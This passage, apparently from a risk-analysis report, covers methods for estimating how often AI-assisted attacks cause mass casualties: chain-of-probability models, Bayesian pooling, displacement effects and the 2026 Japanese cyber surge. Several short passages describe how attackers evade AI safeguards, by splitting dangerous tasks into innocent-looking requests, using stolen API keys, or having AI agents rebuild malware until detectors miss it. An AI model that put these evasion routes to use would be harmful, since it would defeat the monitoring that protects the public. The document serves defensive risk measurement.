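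The baseline's weakest estimates are of how often each step fails, because failed attacks rarely become public. The models also assume that attackers can fully use an AI system's abilities and that defences stay the same.

SaferAI handles dependence between steps by asking experts for the chance of each step given success at the one before. This works if the experts take that success to mean the attacker has completed all the earlier steps too. In the example with one skilled group in ten, a group that has succeeded at the first two stages has a 52% chance at the third, but the estimate would be 33% if we knew only that it had succeeded at the second.

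Dependence between the other factors is harder to handle. Profitable attacks attract more attackers, and heavy losses make defenders spend more. Suppose half of all years have 100 successful attacks costing $1 million each, and the other half have 300 costing $3 million each. Average damage is $500 million a year, but multiplying the average number of attacks per year (200) by the average of the two costs ($2 million) gives only $400 million.

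SaferAI's researchers accept that treating the factors as independent is a limitation. They could link the factors with copulas, functions that join separate distributions, but experts would then have to estimate the strength of each link, and the researchers argue that poor estimates might cancel out the benefit. That is a reasonable defence of the simpler model, but it doesn't remove the error. An analyst can at least recalculate the total with a few plausible links and report how much it changes.

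### From a laboratory test to the risk of an epidemic

Righetti's model of bioterrorism, written for the research organisation GovAI, converts the result of a capability test into a yearly risk. In the test, some science graduates would get help from AI and others would not. Righetti asks what the risk would be if AI let an extra 10% of the graduates make an influenza virus in a laboratory, and could also help produce attack plans that an expert panel judged satisfactory.

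The table gives his central estimates for three groups of people, with the change that AI would bring. The last row multiplies the others.

| | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory | 20%, rising to 40% | 1%, rising to 11% | 0.1%, rising to 1% |
| Could also overcome practical obstacles and avoid the police | 67% | 33% | 33% |
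| Would try in a given year, per million people | 0.3 | 0.03, rising to 0.06 | 0.01, rising to 0.02 |
| Expected releases a year | 0.006, rising to 0.012 | 0.002, rising to 0.044 | 0.0007, rising to 0.013 |

Righetti estimates that a release has a 20% chance of starting an epidemic, which he defines as more than 10,000 deaths. His central estimates imply a yearly risk of 0.17% without AI and 1.4% with it. His published figures, 0.15% and 1.0%, come from a simulation that draws each number from a range. Because an epidemic could kill millions, he estimates 2,000 expected deaths a year without AI and 14,000 with it. Eleven outside reviewers gave somewhat lower probabilities.

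In the table, biology PhDs account for about 70% of expected releases without AI but only 18% with it, because the other two groups are so much larger. The result therefore depends heavily on whether a volunteer trial predicts what would-be attackers could do. Righetti calculates that 63% of the graduates' successes without AI would come from people who persist for at least a year, though few would persist that long. To add much risk, AI would have to help novices succeed within three to six months.

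Righetti also accounts for dependence. Someone who manages the laboratory work is probably unusually capable or determined, and so more likely to overcome the practical obstacles. He therefore raises the value in the third row by judgement instead of adding a formal correlation. This keeps the model simple but makes the size of the adjustment hard to check.

The least certain row is the share of people who would try. If the same shares apply to everyone in each group, two to three people worldwide would make a serious attempt each year without AI, and about five would with it. Investigators could compare these estimates with the number of plots they detect, after adjusting for those they miss. Precursor data could therefore be used to test part of the model, which was built without them.

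### Scenarios that nobody has attempted

Observed attempts can inform an estimate only for the kinds of attack that people have already tried. SaferAI's method has trouble with new kinds because it starts from a baseline number of attackers and multiplies it by the effect of AI. If no amateur has ever attacked the control systems of a uranium plant, the baseline is zero, and the result is zero however large the effect of AI is.

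*Dark Speculation* calls the wider mistake the Lucretius problem, which is assuming that nothing worse than the worst past event can happen. The paper sorts catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those nobody has thought of. Learning about the last kind by waiting for them to happen would be slow and damaging, so the paper proposes deliberately trying to imagine them first.

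In repeated rounds, writers would produce detailed stories of catastrophes for insurance underwriters to assess. Each story would include the actions that caused the catastrophe and the points at which someone could have stopped it. An agency would combine and publish the underwriters' probability estimates before the next round began. The paper argues that the process could also calm exaggerated fears, since underwriters can give an implausible story a very low probability.

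The US government's terrorism insurance programme is a partial precedent. It asks insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive material in Atlanta, with the street corner, time and wind direction specified. Insurers can work out these losses from the buildings and workers they cover. The programme did not ask them to estimate how likely such an attack was, and they have no comparable records for doing so.

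Scenarios can also be too specific. A bomb at a particular corner at 11 o'clock on a particular Tuesday has almost no chance of happening, so underwriters have to estimate the probability of a class of similar attacks. Someone must decide how wide each class is, and classes that overlap would count the same attacks more than once. Suppose an analyst's known paths to catastrophe have a total probability of 0.0004 a year, and underwriters give ten new scenarios 0.0001 each. The total appears to rise to 0.0014, but if four of the scenarios are versions of paths already on the list, the correct total is 0.001.

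A scenario can help investigators find precursors even if its estimated probability is doubtful. If attackers in the scenario would first need a certain type of equipment or access, investigators can check whether anyone has tried to get it. They could then recognize an attempt that looked like an ordinary theft as a possible step in the scenario.

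## Bayesian models that pool incidents across severity levels

The last stages of an attack have so few records that an analyst needs information from elsewhere. Bayesian statistics gives rules for using it. The analyst states a belief about a rate before looking at the data, then adjusts it according to how well each possible rate explains the data. When several rates are related, the data on those with more records can also inform the estimates of those with fewer. This is called partial pooling.

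### Updating a single rate

The prior is the starting belief, expressed as a probability distribution over the possible values of the rate. The likelihood is the chance of the observed data at each value. Multiplying the two and rescaling the products to add up to 1 gives the posterior, or updated belief. The chance of four years without an AI-assisted mass-casualty attack is 96% if the true rate is 0.01 a year, but only 14% if it is 0.5. The update therefore shifts weight from 0.5 towards 0.01.

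For counts of independent events, a convenient prior is the gamma distribution, because it works like an imaginary record of s events in t years. If the analyst then observes n events in T years, the posterior is another gamma distribution, with a mean of

(s + n) / (t + T)

Suppose an analyst chooses a prior equivalent to observing half an event in 50 years. Its mean is 0.010 a year, which happens to match Righetti's estimate for future AI that gives attackers substantial help. Because the prior counts as 50 years of data, four years without an attack lower the mean only to 0.5/54, or about 0.009, and the top of the 95% range only from 0.050 to 0.047.

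The table shows the effect of other priors.

| Prior | Mean before the data | After four years with no attack | After four years with one attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half an event in 500 years | 0.001 | 0.00099 | 0.0030 |
| Half an event in 50 years | 0.010 | 0.0093 | 0.028 |
| Half an event in 5 years | 0.10 | 0.056 | 0.17 |
| 0.001 events in 0.001 years | 1 | 0.00025 | 0.25 |

*Comparative Assessment of Severe Accidents Risk in the Energy Sector*, by Spada, Burgherr and Hirschberg, uses the prior in the last row to estimate how often accidents in the coal, oil and gas industries kill at least five people. Statisticians call such a broad prior non-informative, since almost any data will outweigh it. It did no harm there because even the smallest dataset contained 77 accidents. With no events, however, a prior meant to express ignorance gives a very confident estimate of one attack every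 4,000 years, the lowest in the table.

### How reactor analysts pool plant data

Reactor analysts have long faced a similar problem with equipment. A pump at one plant may run for years without failing, but it could still fail. Using the average failure rate across all plants would ignore differences in design and maintenance.

In a two-stage model, analysts first use records from many plants to estimate how the failure rate varies between them. They then use that distribution as the prior for each plant and update it with the plant's own record. According to *Modeling Rare Events Under Uncertainties* (El-Gheriani, 2017), Kaplan published an early version in 1983 that combined three sources of failure data for one machine.

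Suppose, with invented numbers, that the records of many plants suggest a prior worth two pump failures in ten years.

| Plant | Its own record | Its own rate | Partially pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 failures in 5 years | 0 | 2/15 = 0.13 |
| B | 4 failures in 5 years | 0.8 | 6/15 = 0.40 |
| C | 40 failures in 50 years | 0.8 | 42/60 = 0.70 |

Plants B and C have the same failure rate, but C's estimate moves less because it has ten times as much data.

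A full hierarchical model also puts a prior, called a hyper-prior, on the numbers that describe the whole population of plants. If the plants' records are similar, the model infers that their true rates are close together and pulls each estimate strongly towards the average. If the records differ widely, each estimate stays nearer to the plant's own observed rate. The model needs records from a fair number of plants to estimate how much they differ, and with only two or three plants it has to rely on the hyper-prior.

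### Escalation from one severity level to the next

Analysts can pool severity levels in the same way, by treating the chances of moving up from each level as related. The table gives invented counts of cyberattacks on hospitals.

| Severity | Attacks at least this severe | Share that reached the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders enter the network | 10,000 | 4% |
| The hospital has to delay treatment | 400 | 3% |
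| At least one patient dies | 12 | 0% |
| At least 100 patients die | 0 | no data |

An analyst who estimates the last observed step alone might start with a uniform prior, which treats every chance from 0% to 100% as equally likely. This prior has the same effect as one success in two imaginary trials. After 12 fatal attacks, none of which killed 100 people, the estimated chance that a fatal attack kills at least 100 is 1/14, or about 7%. In another period with 12 fatal attacks, the expected number of attacks that large would be 12 × 1/14, or about 0.86.

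The two earlier steps suggest a lower chance. A prior worth 3.5 successes in 100 trials has a mean of 3.5%. After the same 12 attacks, the estimate is 3.5/112, or about 3%, which implies an expected 0.38 attacks with at least 100 deaths. Pooling more than halves the estimate without any new evidence about attacks on that scale.

The prior's weight of 100 trials is a judgement. Chance could explain the difference between the observed shares of 4% and 3%, so the data would allow a much heavier prior. A much lighter prior would also be defensible, because two steps are far too few to show how much escalation probabilities usually vary.

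Suppose the analyst adds a fifth level, for attacks that kill at least 10,000 people. No attack has killed 100, so there are no trials of the step from 100 deaths to 10,000. The likelihood is therefore the same for every possible value of that step's probability, and the posterior equals the prior. A uniform prior, with a mean of 50%, gives 0.43 expected attacks at the fifth level, while the pooled prior of 3.5% gives 0.013. The two estimates differ by a factor of 33, and the data in the table can't establish which is closer to the truth. Even a million more intrusion records would help only if the early steps are a guide to the later ones.

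### The Deepwater Horizon study

In April 2010 a blowout at the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killed 11 people and caused a huge oil spill. Earlier spills gave little basis for estimating the chance of such an event. According to BOEM, the US Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, only one platform in US federal waters had spilled 1,000 barrels or more since 1980, during Hurricane Rita in 2005. The last spill of at least 10,000 barrels had been in 1970. *Precursor Analysis for Offshore Oil and Gas Drilling* (Cooke, Ross and Stern, 2011) proposed that regulators learn instead from precursors of a blowout, such as kicks, in which fluid under pressure flows into the well, and failures of the valves that should seal it.

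Yang, Khan and Lye (2013), in *Precursor-based hierarchical Bayesian approach for rare event frequency estimation*, combined precursor data from different sources in a hierarchical model and applied it to the Deepwater Horizon accident. The model used hyper-priors to represent differences between the sources. To test it, they also applied a conventional Bayesian method without hyper-priors to the same accident. The hierarchical model was more sensitive to changes in the precursor data, and they concluded that it made fuller use of sparse and indirect evidence.

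A stronger reaction is an advantage only if the changes reflect real danger. If rigs began to report a larger share of their kicks, the more sensitive model would raise its estimate more than the other model, even though the danger had not changed. As with the estimators of core damage frequency, comparing the two methods on real data cannot show which is more accurate.

El-Gheriani, whose thesis supervisor co-wrote the study, points out that the counts of Gulf of Mexico blowouts in this and related research included some caused by ship collisions and storms. A well that fails because a ship hits the platform provides little information about wells that fail from internal causes. Precursor data in this field also tend to come from a mix of regions, types of well and stages of drilling.

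The spill records show how often large spills escalate into larger ones. In a later analysis, BOEM puts the long-run rate of platform spills at 0.22 per billion barrels of oil for spills of at least 1,000 barrels and 0.06 for those of at least 10,000, so about 27% of spills that reached the lower threshold also reached the higher one. For 1996 to 2010, the rates were 0.25 and 0.13, which suggests a chance of about a half, but that figure appears to come from just two spills. Using the long-run record as a prior to stabilize this estimate would count Macondo twice, because that spill is in both datasets.

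### When different rates can share a prior

Partial pooling assumes that the rates are exchangeable, which means that before seeing the data, the analyst has no reason to expect any particular rate to be higher than the others. Swapping their labels would therefore not change the prior, although the rates themselves may differ.

Coal mining shows how badly this assumption can fail. Spada and colleagues analysed groups of countries separately because their regulations and safety cultures differed, and analysed China on its own because its records before 1994 missed many accidents. The table shows their counts as rates per unit of electricity the coal could generate.

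| Coal producers | Accidents with at least 5 deaths | Accidents per 1,000 gigawatt-years | Average deaths per accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD countries, 1970–2008 | 87 | 4.6 | 26 |
| Non-OECD countries except China, 1970–2008 | 162 | 16 | 36 |
| China, 1994–1999 | 818 | 429 | 14 |
| China, 2000–2008 | 1,214 | 163 | 13 |

At the OECD rate, China would have had about nine severe accidents from 1994 to 1999, but it had 818. A single pooled rate would be about 60 accidents per 1,000 gigawatt-years, which is 13 times too high for the OECD and seven times too low for China in the 1990s. The groups also differ in severity, and the group with the most frequent accidents does not have the deadliest ones. *Bayesian Data Analysis of Severe Fatal Accident Risk in the Oil Chain* (Eckle and Burgherr, 2013) likewise separates OECD from non-OECD countries in modelling nine activities in the oil industry.

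With hundreds of accidents in a group, the group's own data would soon outweigh a poor prior. AI misuse has too few severe incidents for that, and there are good reasons to doubt that its escalation steps are exchangeable. In the hospital example, whether an intrusion delays treatment depends mostly on the hospital's backups and network design. But whether an attack that kills one patient goes on to kill 100 may depend on how many hospitals share the same software and whether the attacker wants money or mass deaths.

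Uneven reporting can also make steps look similarly likely when they are not. If hospitals report every delay in treatment but only a tenth of intrusions, the true number of intrusions is 100,000, and the first step had a 0.4% chance instead of 4%. The second step, at 3%, would then be more than seven times as likely as the first, so there would be little reason to expect the next one to be near 3.5%.

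An analyst can treat two probabilities as partly linked, rather than as interchangeable or unrelated. *An application of copulas to accident precursor analysis* argues that a Bayesian analysis of precursors needs a joint prior, which specifies how strongly one probability is linked to another. Someone still has to decide how strong that link is. With such a prior, evidence that a backup works well in ordinary use would raise confidence in how it performs during an attack, but by less than a test during a real attack would.

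### Checks on a pooled estimate

The simplest check is to vary the prior, as the table does for the chance that a fatal hospital attack kills at least 100 people.

| Prior | Mean before the data | Mean after 0 of 12 | Expected attacks with 100 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 successes in 10 trials | 3.5% | 1.6% | 0.19 |
| 3.5 in 100 | 3.5% | 3.1% | 0.38 |
| 35 in 1,000 | 3.5% | 3.5% | 0.42 |
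| 20 in 100 | 20% | 18% | 2.1 |

Changing the weight of the prior matters less here than changing its mean. The data can't rule out the last row, because even if each fatal attack had a 20% chance of killing at least 100 people, all 12 would stay below 100 deaths about 7% of the time. In a hierarchical model, the analyst should vary the hyper-prior too. Some very broad hyper-priors do not add up to a finite total, and the posterior can have the same problem. When it does, the software reports estimates even though no valid posterior distribution exists.

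The shape of the severity distribution is another prior assumption. Eckle and Burgherr used a generalised Pareto distribution for deaths in oil accidents. Spada and colleagues averaged the results of six distributions, weighting each by how well it fitted. The generalised Pareto received a weight of 0.00 in all eight datasets. Nearly all the weight went to the log-normal and the inverse Gaussian, which has a thinner tail. But the weights depend on how well each distribution fits all the accidents, most of which were small. A distribution with little weight can still determine the tail. For example, if one with a 5% weight puts the chance of more than 1,000 deaths at one in 1,000 and another with a 95% weight puts it at one in a million, the first contributes 98% of the averaged probability.

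Another check is to leave out one level and predict its count. If the step from delayed treatment to a death had the same 4% chance as the step before it, 400 attacks that delayed treatment would lead to about 16 fatal ones, with a 95% range from 8 to 24. The 12 fatal attacks in the table fall within that range. A count of 60 would have shown that the steps were not alike. This result supports pooling the first two steps, but it provides no direct evidence about the third.

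The analyst should also let the chance that a fatal attack kills at least 100 people differ between groups of attackers, because a pooled model can give a similar estimate now but a much lower one if the more dangerous group becomes more active. Suppose that extortionists carried out ten of the 12 fatal attacks and people seeking mass deaths carried out two. With priors of 1 in 100 for the extortionists and 2 in 10 for the others, the expected number of attacks with at least 100 deaths is 0.42, close to the pooled 0.38. If the second group's fatal attacks then doubled to four, the estimate would rise to 0.76, but the pooled estimate would rise only to 0.44.

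Comparing each posterior with its prior shows how much the data contributed. The chance of escalation from one death to 100 changed from 3.5% to 3.1%, and the chance for the level above did not change.

### Explicit priors and narrow intervals

Defenders of Bayesian models argue that every estimate of a rare catastrophe depends on assumptions, and that a prior at least makes them visible. A critic who thinks 3.5% is too low can replace it with 20% and recalculate the answer in a minute. An analyst who extends a power law beyond the largest observed attack also makes an assumption about unobserved attacks, but the choice of curve hides it.

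Critics reply that few readers will do this, because the result looks like a measurement. With the pooled prior, the expected number of attacks that kill at least 100 people is 0.38, with a 95% range from 0.09 to 0.84. With the uniform prior, the range is 0.02 to 3.0, about four times as wide, although both analysts had seen the same 12 fatal attacks. The pooled range also doesn't include uncertainty about whether the steps belong together.

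The defenders have the better argument if the analyst publishes the weight of the prior next to the interval. The prior accounts for 100 of the 112 trials behind the estimate of 0.38, and for 50 of the 54 years behind the rate of 0.009 a year.

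## Attackers who adapt and models that change

A tail fit, a chain of conditional probabilities and a Bayesian update all assume stationarity, meaning that next year's attacks will arise in the same way as those on record. AI misuse violates this assumption in at least four ways. More people use AI, models become more capable, companies change their safeguards and detection, and attackers adapt.

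Any of these changes can move the number of recorded incidents in one direction and the danger in the other.

| Source of change | Count rises while danger falls | Count falls while danger rises |
|---|---|---|
| More use | New users set off false alarms, while defenders' own use of AI closes security gaps | Use shifts to privately run models that nobody monitors |
| Stronger models | Companies use a better model to uncover old break-ins and repair the flaws behind them | An attacker needs one request where a weaker model needed 20 |
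| Safeguards and detection | A new classifier catches attackers whom the old one missed | A company narrows its classifier to spare legitimate users and misses more attackers |
| Attackers' responses | Banned users open many new accounts but get little done with each | Attackers split a dangerous task into innocent-looking requests |

A steady count can also be misleading, because a gang's ransom attack and a state's attempt to disable a power grid each count as one incident. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was handling about four nationally significant incidents a week in both late 2025 and 2026, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). But by 2026 it traced most of them to hostile governments instead of criminals.

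Companies often change how they detect misuse based on what they learned from earlier cases. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026, then updated its classifiers to catch the highest-risk attackers. Someone who behaved the same way after the update would be more likely to appear in the next count.

Attackers learn from detection as well. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware, and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it. Detections of that malware could fall to zero without any fall in attacks. In another case, a hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that give software access to a model. The activity appeared to come from the keys' owners, so an analyst who counted accounts would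 have counted victims as attackers.

### Displacement

Displacement occurs when a blocked attacker switches to another tool, target, method or time. The classic evidence comes from American airports, which installed metal detectors in 1973, and hijackings fell sharply. Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) compared four counterterrorism policies from 1973 to 1986 and found that metal detectors were the most successful.

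Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, then examined what happened to other kinds of attack. They used quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988 and a vector autoregression, a model in which the number of attacks of each type depends on recent numbers of every type, to test whether the numbers shifted when a policy took effect. Metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but increased kidnappings, assassinations and sieges with hostages. In the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders explains that terrorists economise on scarce resources much as businesses do, so they switch to similar attacks when one kind becomes harder to carry out.

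The new attacks may be worse than the old ones. According to the US National Science Foundation, Sandler concluded that a shift from attacking facilities to attacking people may have reduced the number of recorded incidents but increased the human toll. In a hypothetical example, a safeguard prevents 100 attacks that would have killed one person each, but 30 of the attackers switch to attacks that kill four people each. The number of attacks falls by 70%, but deaths rise from 100 to 120.

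Airport metal detectors may not explain all of the fall in hijackings, because the United States and Cuba also agreed in February 1973 to return or prosecute hijackers. A systematic review summarised by Public Safety Canada found almost no high-quality evaluations of counterterrorism measures. It reported that metal detectors reduce hijackings but described displacement only as a possibility.

Research on ordinary crime suggests that displacement is usually partial. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder to commit in a particular place. They found displacement in 26% of 574 observations and the opposite, a benefit that spread beyond the targeted places or crimes, in 27%. Reviews of police patrols concentrated on high-crime streets also find that most of the crime does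 not move to nearby streets.

These findings may not apply to AI. A burglar has to learn a new neighbourhood, but a user can paste a question that one chatbot refused into another within seconds. Anthropic reports that users it blocked in 2026 returned within days and sent refused requests to other models.

When one defender deters attacks, displacement can also increase attacks on others. *Targeting by Transnational Terrorist Groups* (2010) models terrorist operations as a network linking countries where plots start to countries they target. If the United States deterred attacks on itself without reducing the overall supply of terrorism, the model predicts sharp increases in attacks on most other OECD countries.

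An analyst should therefore study several AI companies' records together, as Enders and Sandler did with types of attack. If one company detects 50 fewer plots after adding a safeguard and its competitors detect 20 more, about 40% of the missing plots may have moved to competitors. The true share that moved elsewhere could be higher, because plotters who switched to privately run models would leave no record with any company.

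### The cyber surge of autumn 2026

Japanese companies must report leaks of personal information to a government commission within three to five days of discovering them. The table combines figures from Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) and Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).

| Period | Reports of unauthorised access | Reports per day |
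|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April to June 2026 | under 200 a month | under 7 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10 |
| 1 to 16 October 2026 | 830 | 52 |

A forecast based on the September rate would have predicted about 160 reports for those 16 days. Chance cannot explain a gap that large, but attacks may not have risen as much as reports. Toshio Nawa, a security expert interviewed for *日本企業が「サイバー攻撃はAIのせい」にして目を背ける“本当の原因”* (2026) on the Japanese technology site @IT, noted that some of the disclosures since September concerned older break-ins that companies had only just discovered.

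A single attack can also produce many reports. A November attack on one Japanese data service led to breaches affecting about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each company filed a report, that attack would add more reports than the commission received from April to mid-October. A private survey in the same article counted only 237 breaches in November, so it must count in a different unit from the commission.

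The evidence on AI's role developed quickly. In interviews with @IT between 6 and 9 October, Nawa saw too little basis to attribute the incidents to AI. Another expert, Hiroshi Kawaguchi, thought attackers had probably used AI but said there was no proof. On 19 October, the security company GMO announced that it had confirmed the use of ARTEX, an AI tool that finds and attacks weaknesses with little human help. eSecurity Planet's *ARTEX AI Tool Linked to Cyberattacks on Japanese Companies* (2026) reports that investigators linked the attack servers to eight companies that had disclosed breaches. By mid-November, a Japanese-led investigation had found about 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven attacks, according to The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026).

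Attackers clearly used AI against Japanese companies, but it is unclear how much of the increase AI caused. The eight companies account for less than 1% of the 1,133 reports from September and early October, though the true share could be higher because investigators examined only some of the attackers' servers. Other explanations are possible. One expert told @IT that login details for almost all the victims had been on sale shortly before the attacks.

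British evidence points the same way but includes no counts. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that experts had seen a surge in newly discovered software flaws but no matching rise in attacks that exploited them. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). An analyst who relied on the earlier statement would have missed a rise that had already begun.

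The NCSC also said that the attacks were "noisy" and easy to detect, which could exaggerate the rise. Suppose defenders notice 20% of attacks carried out by hand and 60% of those carried out by AI. If 1,000 attacks a month switch from people to AI, detections triple from 200 to 600, although the number of attacks hasn't changed. If attacks then triple to 3,000 a month, but attackers use quieter tools that defenders notice only 10% of the time, detections would fall by half to 300.

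Neither Kawaguchi nor the NCSC thought the weaknesses were new. Kawaguchi said they had existed for months or years and that the victims had been lucky. If so, earlier records partly reflect attackers' limited time to examine targets rather than the strength of the defences. AI that finds weaknesses with little effort could remove that protection from thousands of companies at once. A conditional probability estimated from earlier break-ins would then be too low.

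### Whether incidents are becoming more severe

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that the worst incidents are becoming more severe, even though its index suggests that incidents per unit of use are falling. It says AI agents are gaining abilities faster than they are becoming reliable, so companies give them tasks where a mistake can do more harm. The length of task that agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months, so it grows about eightfold in a year. Loss records from a year ago would describe agents doing much smaller jobs.

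This mechanism is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. The evidence is mainly a few prominent cases, from the 2022 incident over Air Canada's refund policy to lawsuits in 2025 and 2026 over deaths and the unauthorised practice of law. A lawsuit filed in 2025 may concern harm that began earlier.

The Japanese figures allow a rough check of whether data breaches became more severe. Between April and mid-October, six breaches each exposed more than 10 million people's records, four of them in the first 16 days of October. Breaches of this size made up 0.48% of reports in those 16 days, compared with 0.16% earlier. But if severity had not changed, there would still have been a 17% chance of at least four of the six falling among the October reports, so the data are consistent with breaches becoming more severe but do not establish it.

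As with fraud complaints, one large attack may be split across many reports of modest severity, so severity per report could fall even as severity per attack rose.

### Brown and Cox's objection

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that methods designed for engineered systems are generally unjustified for terrorism. Terrorists can research their options before choosing one, and may learn things the defender doesn't know. The defender's probabilities can then be a poor guide to what attackers will do, even if they come from unbiased, well-calibrated experts.

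Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of ten hospitals has an independent 10% chance of having a flaw that would let an attacker in. An attacker who picks one at random succeeds 10% of the time. An attacker who can scan all ten first, and attacks only a hospital with the flaw, succeeds whenever there is at least one:

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

The defender's estimate of 10% was right for each hospital, but the chance of a successful attack on at least one of the ten is more than six times as high. Acting on an estimate can also make it wrong. If the defender protects the five hospitals that seem most at risk, attackers who notice will try the other five.

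Defenders of probabilistic analysis accept part of this criticism. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) had already argued in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* that no single method was likely to be enough, and they treated probabilistic analysis as one of several useful approaches.

Another reply is that analysts can derive the probability of an attack from the attackers' choices instead of assuming a fixed rate. Paté-Cornell and Seth Guikema built such a model in 2002. It used one diagram for the terrorists' decisions, including their choice of weapon, target and means of delivery, and another for the US government's decisions. The model relied on analysts' beliefs about what terrorists knew and wanted.

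Brown and Cox object convincingly to applying one success rate to every target or carrying it forward after defences change. But an analyst who models attackers' choices still needs probabilities for whatever the analyst doesn't know about the attackers. Brown and Cox recommend robust decision analysis, which looks for measures that work acceptably under many assumptions about attackers. That can help a company choose safeguards, but it does not give a regulator or an insurer the frequency they need.

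### Remedies and their costs

A change-point test looks for a date when a rate shifted. The analyst can name the date in advance, as Enders and Sandler did, or let a computer search for it. Such a test would easily detect the jump in Japanese reports, though it would not identify the cause. When events are rare, the test needs many years of data. If attacks doubled from one a year to two, an analyst who knew the old rate and the date of the change would still need about nine years of data for a four-in-five chance of detecting the increase at the 5% level.

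Abraham and colleagues searched for change points in deepfake incidents. For driverless cars, they assumed that risk moves between several unobserved levels and used a hidden Markov model to infer the current level from the incidents. They chose six levels to match the six phases in their framework, since 75 incidents over 128 months were too few to determine the number of levels. They concluded that neither method was adequate without experts to interpret the results.

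A simpler remedy is to give old data less weight, but this discards evidence that is already scarce. If the weight halves with each year of age, four years of data count as only 1.35 years. The upper bound from four years without a catastrophe rises from 0.75 to 2.2 catastrophes a year. Waiting longer would hardly help, because even an endless record would count as only 1.44 years and give an upper bound of 2.1. Down-weighting therefore suits fraud or data breaches better than mass-casualty attacks.

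A time-varying model keeps all the data but lets the rate drift. The analyst has to decide how fast it can drift, and the uncertainty grows with the length of the forecast. Suppose the logarithm of the rate changes at random each month with a standard deviation of 0.2, or about 20%. Starting from a known rate, the 95% range after three months runs from half that rate to twice it. After a year it runs from a quarter to four times, and after three years from a tenth to ten times. Even this model allows too little change to account for Japan, where the fivefold rise from September to October was about eight standard deviations.

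Of these remedies, only game models can predict displacement before it happens. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) describes models in which a government acts first and terrorists then choose their attacks in response. Suppose an attack on a hospital has a 30% chance of causing $10 million of harm, and an attack on a water company has a 20% chance of causing $8 million. Attackers who want to do the most harm choose the hospital, where the expected harm is $3 million. A new safeguard cuts their chance of success there to 10%. Expected harm would fall to $1 million if they kept attacking the hospital, but a game model predicts that they will switch to the water company, so expected harm falls only to $1.6 million.

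The drawback is that the answer depends on what attackers want. If they wanted ransoms and water companies never paid, they might stay with hospitals or give up. An analyst can run the model with several plausible aims, but may have no data to show which is right.

Finally, analysts can limit their forecasts to the next few months and update them often. Models and attackers have less time to change over a short period, and analysts can soon check forecasts of common incidents against what happened. But a three-month forecast is little help to a government deciding whether to build vaccine factories that take years to complete. For such decisions, an analyst has to give a separate estimate for each plausible combination of AI progress and attackers' responses, and accept a much wider range of estimates.

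## Assembling an estimate and checking it

Suppose a regulator asks how often AI-assisted attacks will kill at least 1,000 people. An analyst could answer by tail extrapolation or precursor analysis, but with the invented figures used so far, the two answers differ by a factor of more than 200.

For the tail extrapolation, the analyst treats the 1,500 AI incidents estimated from two overlapping databases as one year's total and assumes that each did harm equivalent to at least one death. With a tail exponent of 1.4, as for deadly terrorist attacks, the answer is

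1,500 × 1,000^(−1.4) ≈ 0.09 attacks a year

or about one every 11 years. An exponent of 1.6 gives 0.02 and an exponent of 1.2 gives 0.38. The precursor estimate is 0.0004 attacks a year, or one every 2,500 years, from the earlier worked chain that began with two serious plans a year.

### Why the estimates differ

The exponent does not explain the gap. It would have to be about 2.2 for 1,500 incidents to imply only 0.0004 attacks.

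The choice of incidents matters far more. Most of the 1,500 are frauds, break-ins and other harms that the analyst converted to deaths at $14.2 million per death. The extrapolation therefore covers any harm worth $14.2 billion, which a cyberattack could cause without killing anyone. If only 15 of the incidents were deliberate attacks that killed someone, extrapolating from them would give 0.0009 attacks a year, about twice the precursor estimate.

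The analyst could also close the gap by raising the precursor estimate. If groups can try again and learn from their failures, it rises to 0.073, close to the original 0.09. So the two methods can agree on about one attack every 12 years or on one every 1,000 years or more, depending on which assumptions the analyst changes. Their agreement is evidence only if the analyst settled on the assumptions before comparing the results.

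Averaging the two estimates would hide this disagreement. The ordinary average of 0.09 and 0.0004 is 0.045, while the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 0.006. The ordinary average is about half the larger estimate, and it would hardly change if the precursor estimate were ten times lower. Averaging works when several estimates of the same quantity have independent errors, but these two cover different events. A regulator who cares about both costly cyberattacks and mass killings needs a figure for each.

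A weighted average makes sense if both models describe the same events and the analyst doesn't know which is right. But the weight largely determines the answer. If the analyst gives the tail extrapolation a 10% chance of being right, the average is 0.01 attacks a year, and nearly all of that comes from the extrapolation.

### Checks on the analyst's own data

An analyst should start by leaving out the largest incidents, fitting the curve to the smaller ones, and using it to predict how many were left out. With an exponent of 1.4, about 60 of the 1,500 incidents should cause harm equivalent to at least ten deaths. An actual count of about 40 to 80 would be consistent with the curve, while 150 would mean that the tail is heavier than the fitted curve.

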